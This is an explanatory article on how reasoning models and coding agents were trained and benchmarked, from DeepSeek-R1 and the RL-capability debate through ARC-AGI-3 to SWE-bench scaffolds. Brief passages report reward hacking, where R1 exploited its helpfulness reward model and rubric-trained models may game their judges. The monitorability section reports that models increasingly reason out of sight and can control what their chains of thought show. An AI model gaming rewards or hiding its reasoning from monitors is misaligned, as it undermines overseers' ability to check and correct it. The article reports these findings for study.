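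The answers also grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though the reward did not depend on length. Longer answers were presumably correct more often, so training reinforced them. Accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens per answer after step 8,200.

DeepSeek's researchers counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found them five to seven times as common after the increase during training. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one transcript, the model gets partway through an equation, writes "Wait, wait", announces an "aha moment" and starts again. DeepSeek presents this as reasoning behaviour that emerged without being taught.

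The word counts are weaker evidence of self-correction than the scores are. Longer answers tend to contain more of every word, and the late surge in "wait" came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit. The model can also write "wait" without then correcting anything. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, praised DeepSeek's openness but thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the model, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

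The phrase "no human reasoning examples" also applies only to the reinforcement learning. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages held answers from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company says that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs. As a check, DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before o1. The model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, and leaked o1 reasoning cannot explain that gain. Whether such training creates new ability or makes existing ability more reliable is a separate dispute.

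### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to use because it mixed English and Chinese within a chain of thought and was poor at following instructions and writing. DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages and tested the model after each. In the table, IFEval measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures its win rate on open-ended requests, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

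| Version | Training stage | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable chains | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
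| R1 | Reinforcement learning with checks and preference models | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

To train Dev1, DeepSeek sampled chains of thought from R1-Zero and kept those that were readable and reached the right answer. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote them in a conversational style. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on this small set, and the result followed instructions better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on the AIME. The next stage of training recovered most of those points. It also added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the chains easier to read but slightly lowered coding scores in a test on a smaller model.

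Dev2 then generated several answers to each of many problems, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, as in the 2022 STaR method, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set. The final stage of training still used automatic checks for reasoning, and used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

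DeepSeek used those preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. In longer runs, the helpfulness model's score kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell, because the model was learning to exploit the helpfulness model's scoring. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, argues that learned rewards were feasible at this point only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

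The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. OpenAI reported 79.2% for a December 2024 version of o1, up from the 74.4% it announced in September. On the 2025 exam, which neither company could have used in training, R1 solved 75% of the problems and the December version of o1 solved 80%.

R1 also used more tokens on harder problems, from fewer than 100 for 1 + 1 to more than 18,000 for the hardest contest problems. Taking a vote among 64 short answers was no substitute for longer reasoning, as it raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only four points.

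### Distillation and cost

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 800,000 examples and used no reinforcement learning. The smallest scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, three times GPT-4o's score, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6%.

DeepSeek also trained a base model of that size directly with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, but it reached only 47.0%. So once one large model has learned good ways to reason, other models can be trained to copy them with little computation. DeepSeek's researchers think that going beyond human intelligence may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

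DeepSeek reported that training R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and R1's own training took 41,000. The total excludes the base model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American, and preparatory experiments on smaller models. Reasoning training therefore added about 5% to the cost of pretraining, so developers could afford to do much more of it.

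### Why it worked in 2024

Language models had been rewarded for right answers before R1, and GRPO was already a year old when R1 came out. In *DeepSeekMath*, the algorithm raised a seven-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a useful gain but much smaller than R1-Zero's. That model was small, its rewards came from a neural network, and its answers were limited to 1,024 tokens. R1-Zero differed in all three ways. In the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) likewise name hard questions, a reliable verifier and sufficient compute as the key to bringing out what a pretrained model can do.

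The base model matters because a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. If it solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of 16 answers has an 81% chance of including a correct one. At 1% the chance is 15%, and at 0.1% it is under 2%. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful progress on the AIME and became repetitive as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. Qwen2-Math-7B also improved despite being smaller, probably because its specialised mathematical training gave it enough early successes to learn from.

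Exact checks allowed the training to run for thousands of steps without the model learning to fool a grader. DeepSeek had also tried two alternatives without success. The first was a reward model that scores each step of a solution, which required judgements that neither people nor models could supply well at scale. The second was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's AlphaGo used to explore possible moves in Go. This failed because text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to judge partial solutions. Its researchers add that these failures do not prove that either approach is unworkable.

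Long answers also took a lot of compute to generate. R1-Zero's length limit was at least 32 times that of *DeepSeekMath*, and its training run used 512 GPUs for about 198 hours. All these conditions changed together, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

R1 improved on DeepSeek-V3 far less in software engineering than in mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, a vetted set of real programming issues, R1 solved 49.2% and DeepSeek-V3 42.0%. The gain was small because DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks, as evaluating each attempt took too long.

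## 2025 to 2026: what reasoning training adds and where it falls short

Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero far more accurate on AIME problems. The training may have given the model new abilities, or it may have made the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If such training only adds reliability, its gains are limited by what the model learned in pretraining, and further progress has to come from better pretrained models. If it adds new abilities, more training could take a model well beyond what it learned in pretraining.

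### Base models with many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. It used pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. With a single attempt, this measures reliability, while with hundreds it comes closer to measuring what a model can do at all. The models were mainly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the tasks covered mathematics, programming and problems with images.

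The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models, which had not had this training, overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

In one experiment, Yue and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems, then tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones from the same collection.

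| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, single-attempt accuracy on new problems nearly tripled, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by about five percentage points. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

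Yue and colleagues suggest that the cause is how language models explore. A Go program can start from random moves and discover new strategies, but random text almost never solves a mathematics problem. The training therefore depends on the chains of thought that the pretrained model tends to write. It makes the successful ones more likely, but it also makes rarer chains that would have solved other problems less likely. Distillation doesn't have this limit, because the chains come from another model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs beat its base model at every number of attempts.

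Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that the models had solved. On the AIME, the base model had at least one valid chain for five of six such problems, and the trained model had one for four of six. The sample is tiny, but the same pattern appeared in the programming results, where a guess would hardly ever pass a set of software tests.

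The scale of the experiment is a more serious limitation. By step 450, the model had written about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total, and had seen each training problem about 29 times. In the last 300 steps, accuracy rose by 16 points on those problems but only three on new ones, so part of the narrowing may come from overtraining on a small set. The narrowing also did not appear in every run. After 150 steps with Reinforce++, one of five other algorithms tested, the model solved slightly more problems than the base model when each had 256 attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger training runs would overtake the base model.

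### Longer training and graded reasoning

Longer training could plausibly create ability by first improving the steps that harder problems require. Suppose a problem takes three steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in a thousand attempts, too rarely for training to reinforce. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 50%, the model succeeds one time in eight, often enough for training to reinforce the correct solutions. The order of the problems would then matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can create ability in this way.

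Even when the trained model in such an experiment solves problems on which its base model failed every time, the base model might have solved them with more attempts. A model with a one-in-10,000 chance of success on each attempt fails 1,000 attempts in a row about 90% of the time. Whether a result counts as new ability or better reliability therefore depends partly on how many attempts the researchers allow.

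In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) instead used a different measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They conclude that training promotes correct reasoning even though the reward checks only answers. This makes sense because sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to reach the right answer.

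Their measure excludes lucky guesses, but it relies on a grader to check the reasoning, and small grading errors add up over many attempts. A grader that wrongly approves 1% of flawed chains has about a 92% chance of approving at least one out of 256. A high score at large *K* is therefore only as trustworthy as the grader. At small *K*, a better score shows that the model reasons soundly more often, which both sides of the dispute would expect.

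So far, the evidence supports Yue and colleagues for small models and short training runs, but it doesn't settle the question for the largest ones. Reliability is still valuable to a user without an answer key and to an agent that must get many steps right in a row.

### How returns scale with compute

The gains from further training can also run out. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours studying how reward grows with training compute. They measured the reward on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, and found that it follows a saturating curve:

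*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘᵢ𝒹 / *C*)ᴮ)

Here *C* is the compute used so far, *R*₀ is the reward before training and *A* is the ceiling that the reward approaches. *C*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues used the curve to predict the course of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and the run closely matched the prediction. Their best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61, higher than any other recipe they tested, including DeepSeek's.

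With *A* = 0.61, and assuming that *R*₀ is 0.11 and *B* is 1, the reward is 0.155 at a tenth of *C*ₘᵢ𝒹. Ten times the compute raises it to 0.360, and another ten times to 0.565, but the next tenfold increase raises it only to 0.605. In the middle of the curve, each tenfold increase seems to add the same amount, much as in OpenAI's charts for o1, so results from that range alone don't show that the gains are about to shrink.

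*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau typically appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. It compared the saturating curve with a simpler one in which reward rises with the logarithm of compute, without a ceiling. Both fitted the observed training very well. Predictions were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but varied more for programming and planning. Twofold is a small range when companies increase compute tenfold, so these curves are little help in predicting how well the next generation of models will perform.

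The ceiling also depends on the model and the training recipe. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, which summarises Khatri and colleagues' results, longer answers and larger batches raise the ceiling but slow the early gains. A larger model helped most. It used a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to match and then pass an eight-billion-parameter model. Reasoning training therefore does not replace pretraining, and a company that reaches the ceiling with one model can start again from a better one.

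### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, argued that reasoning models break down once problems become complex enough. It tested them on puzzles with adjustable difficulty, such as the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the solver moves a stack of *N* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

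Reasoning models began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi with seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40, so running out of room to write was not the cause. The models also wrote fewer tokens once the puzzles became too hard, according to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025).

That retest also found that some starting positions in another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. It reports that several of the same models, when asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Writing out all 32,767 moves would take over 100,000 tokens. But the test was preliminary, and the models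 may have remembered the program, which is a standard textbook exercise.

Much of the apparent collapse could come from ordinary errors adding up. If the error rate is constant and half of all attempts go wrong by move 40, the model gets each move right about 98.3% of the time and would complete 255 moves without a mistake only about 1% of the time. This does not explain another odd finding by Shojaee and colleagues, that the models wrote less on harder puzzles. They showed that the models of early 2025 could not carry out a long procedure by hand without a mistake. That is a weakness, but a model that can write and run a program can avoid it.

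### ARC-AGI-3 and the proof of VP ≠ VNP

Later models have done well on problems that no textbook procedure solves, but frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize launched it in March 2026. The benchmark puts an AI into small interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, work out what its actions do and plan. People could solve every environment at the launch.

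By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% in November. Both models were tested with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and lets it keep notes as it goes. With a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*) and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. The harness clearly affects scores a great deal, but it can't account for the rise to 70.3%, which came on the standard one.

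Scores also rose quickly on the older ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles similar to those o3 faced in 2024 but harder. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in ARC Prize's annual competition scored 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026. These entries run offline, without access to the largest commercial models.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, accepted that GPT-6 Astra appeared to be a real advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he highlighted the compact notes in which the model recorded the state of an environment and what each control did. He also warned that nobody outside OpenAI knew how the system worked or how robust this ability was. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from reasoning training rather than better pretraining or other changes.

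In mathematics, AI systems have gone beyond problems with known answers. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent of a matrix. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For an *n*-by-*n* matrix, both are sums of *n*! products, and they differ only in the signs. The determinant can be computed with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, such as *n*³. The conjecture is that the permanent has no such shortcut.

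*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least exp(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3)) operations for some constant *c* and large enough *n*. This equals *n* raised to the power *c* (log *n*)^(1/3), which grows with *n*, so the total eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so the number actually needed could still be anywhere in a wide range. The result holds for ordinary numbers and all other number systems except those in which addition and subtraction are the same, where the permanent equals the determinant.

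Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The more famous conjecture that P ≠ NP remains open. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, raised his estimate of the probability that it is true from 95% to 96%.

A proof that mathematicians had sought for more than 45 years can't have been copied from the training data. But it doesn't settle the dispute over reinforcement learning, because a finished proof doesn't show whether a base model could have found it with enough attempts. Exact checking now extends to proofs, which DeepSeek had left out of R1's training.

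People can also do the checking. In the same week, Khanna, Putterman and Song published an algorithm for finding a network's minimum spanning tree, the set of connections with the lowest total weight that links every point. It was the first non-random method to run in time proportional to the network's size, which researchers had wanted for decades. They credit GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas and, in an account Aaronson quotes, describe how they verified the result and then simplified it.

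### Work that no program can grade

All these successes are on tasks where a program or an expert can check whether the result is right. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes training with verifiable rewards as "fundamentally constrained" to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. No program can check whether a legal argument is persuasive or a business plan is wise, and it is unclear how far skills learned on checkable problems carry over to such tasks.

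The gains from reasoning training carry over to other tasks to some extent. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) cites Huan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved other kinds of reasoning more than fine-tuning on worked examples did. It also cites Cheng and colleagues, who found that the transfer was uneven and that rarer tasks needed their own training data.

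DeepSeek's tests of R1 at each training stage are consistent with these mixed results. Training with automatic checks alone improved its answers to open-ended requests only a little, and the final stage, which added preference models, improved them far more. However, a language model judged those answers and may have favoured the same qualities as the preference models.

To train directly on work that can't be checked exactly, developers need another source of reward. One option is to use a second model as a judge. A rubric lists what a good answer must contain, such as "names the relevant statute" or "mentions the main side effect", so that the judge can mark each item separately. This helps most when the items are close to matters of fact. But the judge is still a neural network, and models can learn to exploit it, as R1 did with its preference rewards. A model trained against a rubric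 may learn to mention every item without writing a better answer.

*Escaping the Verifier* proposes learning from demonstrations, which are examples of good answers. Experts in many fields have already written plenty of these. But a very different answer may be just as good as the example, so the method still needs a way to judge answers that do not resemble it. Marcus expected GPT-6 Astra, too, to do best in domains with verifiable answers and to have many problems with open-ended real-world work.

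### Reasoning that is not written down

The models of 2022 needed written steps to solve hard problems, and reasoning training made those steps longer. The newest models can solve harder problems without written steps than earlier models could. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked this for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release. They gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing any steps, and estimated how long a strong student in mathematics competitions would need for each problem. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems estimated to take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got past about six minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

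Better pretraining seems to be a large part of why models reason better without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that they do so when their base model has lower perplexity, and that some architecture changes also help. Perplexity is another way of expressing the pretraining loss. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2, compared with 10 if the probability is 10%. A network still does about the same amount of computation for every token, but a better one apparently gets more useful reasoning out of each pass.

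In OpenAI's study, however, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could make models better at controlling what their chains of thought contain. AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Such control matters for safety because companies read these chains to catch misbehaviour. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers had already noticed in September that GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text.

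These findings make the definition of a reasoning model less clear. In 2024, the term meant a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. In late 2026, a model may solve a problem without writing out any reasoning, even if its predecessor could solve it only with pages of working. The length of the visible chain of thought is therefore no longer a good measure of how much reasoning a model has done or how difficult the problem was for it.

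## 2023 to 2025: from code completion to agents that edit, run and test

A reasoning model can work out how to fix a program, but on its own it can only write the fix down. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading files, editing code, running commands and reacting to the results. The first coding agents came out before o1, and developers later built agents on reasoning models.

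### Code completion and the first loops

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on 159 gigabytes of Python from the code-sharing site GitHub. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, each solved by writing a single function. They counted an answer as correct if it passed unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and check its output. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-3 solved none.

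In June 2021 GitHub (2021) released a preview of Copilot, which used Codex to suggest lines or whole functions as a programmer typed. The programmer still had to run the code and fix any errors. Codex solved 70.2% of the HumanEval problems when it had 100 attempts at each and a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the tests. Chen and colleagues saw this as approximating how programmers try something and then fix it, but Codex made each attempt without using the errors from earlier ones.

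*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) let a model use such feedback to look up facts and play text games, though not to program. The model writes a thought, then an action such as a Wikipedia search. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's text, and the cycle repeats. On questions that needed several Wikipedia articles, ReAct was slightly less accurate overall than chain of thought alone. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed attempts by each method. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with chain of thought alone and none of those with ReAct, but 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

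ReAct did much better on a text game about household tasks, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its success there mainly to worked examples that closely resembled the task. Prompting therefore gave models a format for acting without a general ability to act well. Training looked more promising even in 2022, when an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 3,000 successful sequences of thoughts and actions beat a 62-billion-parameter model that was only prompted.

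### One bug, step by step

A small bug in Django, a framework for building websites, illustrates how a coding agent works. Django accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break. The bug and its fix are real, and appear in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). An agent might fix it like this:

1. The agent reads the bug report, which names Django's username validator.
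2. It searches the project for "UsernameValidator" and opens the file that contains it.
3. It finds two validators, one for plain English letters and one for all alphabets. Both use a pattern that ends in a dollar sign, which in Python also matches just before a final line break.
4. It writes a script that tries "alice" plus a line break on both validators. Both accept the name, so the agent has reproduced the fault.
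5. It changes the end of the first pattern to `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text.
6. It runs the script again and sees that the second validator still accepts the bad name.
7. It corrects the second pattern, then runs the script and Django's existing tests, which all pass.
8. It submits the change as a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and add.

A code-completion tool that fixed only the first validator would have stopped at step 5. Recovering from mistakes matters more as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of finishing 20 steps, but would have a 60% chance if it noticed and repaired half of its mistakes.

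### Tools, scaffolds and memory

The model in this loop still only produces text. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the ordinary software around the model that provides tools, memory and instructions. It gives the model a list of available commands, finds the command in the model's reply, runs it in an isolated copy of the project and adds the output to the model's next input.

In late 2024 Anthropic used a simple scaffold with just two tools, one to run commands and one to view and edit files. To edit a file, the model gave the old text and its replacement. The tool made the change only if the old text appeared exactly once in the file, and otherwise returned an error message so the model could try again. The tool also required full file paths, because models had made mistakes with relative paths after moving to another folder.

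The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The limit was 200,000 tokens for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model that Anthropic tested. At ten tokens per line, a software project with 438,000 lines would take more than four million tokens. The agent therefore has to search for the relevant parts, and the output of its own commands can still fill the window on a long task.

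One remedy is for the scaffold to delete or shorten old output. Another is to have the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. The model can also keep notes in a file and reopen them later. Summaries and notes may leave out a detail that turns out to matter, such as why an earlier fix failed, and the agent may then repeat the mistake. Its edits aren't lost, though, because they remain in the project's files.

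### How SWE-bench works

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built a test for this kind of work from changes that developers had already made. On GitHub, a developer usually submits a fix as a pull request, a proposed set of edits that the project's maintainers can merge. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests and kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks.

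The AI gets the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests that will be used to grade it. Software applies the patch, then runs the tests that the fix should make pass and typically about 50 others that check that nothing else has broken. Every test must pass for the task to count as solved. The human developers' fixes changed 33 lines on average.

The best of the first models, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. A keyword search chose some files, and the model had to write a patch from them without opening other files or running code, so it was not working as an agent. When the search could return up to 27,000 tokens of files, it found none of the right ones in almost half the tasks. Claude 2 solved only 4.8% even when given exactly the right files, so finding them was just part of the problem.

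Later results often use one of two subsets. SWE-bench Lite has 300 relatively self-contained tasks, mostly bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), has 500 tasks that software engineers checked for fairness. Scores on the different sets are not directly comparable.

### Better scaffolds and better models

In March 2024, the start-up Cognition announced Devin, an agent with a command line, code editor and web browser (*Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu, 2024). Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) states that Devin solved 79 of 570 randomly chosen tasks, or 13.86%. In one successful run, Devin copied a faulty line from the bug report, ran the tests, read the error and corrected the line. The report does not name the models behind Devin, so its score doesn't show how much of the gain came from the loop of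 testing and correcting and how much from a better model.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, isolated the effect of the setup by testing the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, in different setups on SWE-bench Lite. The model solved 2.7% of the tasks when it had to write a patch in one go, 11.0% with an ordinary command line, and 18.0% with their scaffold, SWE-agent, whose commands were designed for language models. SWE-agent cost about 13 times as much per task as writing the patch in one go.

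They then changed one feature of SWE-agent at a time:

| Version of SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 18.0% |
| No special command for editing | 10.3% |
| Editing command without a syntax check | 15.0% |
| No special command for searching | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Whole file shown, instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |
| All earlier output kept, instead of the last five results | 15.0% |

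Differences of two or three points on 300 tasks could be chance, but the larger ones show that an interface that is convenient for a person can be bad for a model. When search results came one at a time, the agent tended to look through every match until it ran out of money or context, and it did worse than with no search command. The syntax check rejected edits that would have broken the file, which probably helped because GPT-4 Turbo was poor at recovering from failed edits. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%.

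In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) questioned whether the model should choose its own steps. Their system follows a fixed sequence. The model narrows down where the problem is, from files to functions to lines, then writes 40 candidate patches. It also writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. Software runs these and the project's existing tests, discards the patches that do worst and chooses among the rest by majority vote.

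With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.70 per task, while SWE-agent with the same model solved 18.3% at $2.53. Part of the advantage may come from having 40 patches to choose from, but the result also suggests that the models of 2024 often made poor decisions about what to do next. As *PatchPilot* (2025) points out, Agentless follows a fixed sequence, so it can't go back and look for the bug somewhere else if every patch fails. Its tests were also unreliable. The model wrote a test that reproduced the bug for 213 of the 300 tasks, but only 94 of these tests passed when the human developers' fix was applied.

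Better models made the fixed sequence less necessary. In late 2024 Anthropic's two-tool scaffold left almost every decision to an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified, above the previous best of 45%. Anthropic also ran its other models in the same scaffold, and Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* lists 22% for Claude 3 Opus.

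Scaffolds still made some difference. In December 2024 the open-source scaffold OpenHands ranked third on Verified, while Anthropic's own scaffold ranked ninth with the same Claude model, according to *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024). But by the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Verdent, which sells a coding agent, found only a small gap between its scaffold and Anthropic's. Its *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* concludes that the benchmark is not very sensitive to the design of an agent's tools.

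| What stayed the same | What changed | Test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | One-shot patch to SWE-agent | Lite | 2.7% to 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | SWE-agent to Agentless | Lite | 18.3% to 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without thinking | Claude Code to Verdent | Part of Verified | 76% to 80% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lite | 18.3% to 23.0% |
| Anthropic's two-tool scaffold | Claude 3 Opus to upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Verified | 22% to 49% |

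Scaffolds therefore account for much of the early rise from about 2%, while better models seem to account for most of the large rise that followed. Augment's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* reports a score of 65.4%, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the main model and o1 helping to combine its attempts. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

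### Training agents in executable environments

The first models trained for SWE-bench learned by imitation. Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on human fixes from 37 other projects, training them to write the patch when given the issue and the relevant files. The models solved 0.7% of the benchmark when a keyword search chose the files. Their training data included finished fixes but not the searching, testing and correcting that produced them.

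An agent can learn those steps from its own attempts if it has an executable environment, which is an isolated copy of a project with all its supporting software installed so that code and tests can run. The tests supply a verifiable reward, as matching answers did for R1-Zero in mathematics. For example, an agent might attempt the same bug eight times, and each attempt would earn 1 if the hidden tests pass and 0 if they fail. GRPO then uses these rewards to update the model, as it does in mathematics.

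Each attempt is now a sequence of thoughts and commands, with the computer's responses in between. Training adjusts the probability of the text the model wrote, but not of the responses. Every command in a successful attempt gets the same credit, even a pointless search, so the model needs many attempts to learn which steps helped.

Those attempts are slow. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training. If each had been a ten-minute coding session, finishing them in a week would have taken more than 5,000 environments running at once.

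Training on only part of the job reduces the cost. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a simplified version of Agentless to find the relevant files and applies reinforcement learning only to writing the patch. This makes training simpler, but the model does not practise searching or recovering from a failed test. Another shortcut is to reward patches for resembling the human fix, without running them. This can reward the wrong patches, because a correct program may look quite different from the reference. Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than right ones did.

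Newer environments cover more of a developer's work. *CUA-SWE* (2026) combines coding with operating a computer through its graphical interface, and still uses automatic tests to check the resulting software.

### What reasoning training contributed

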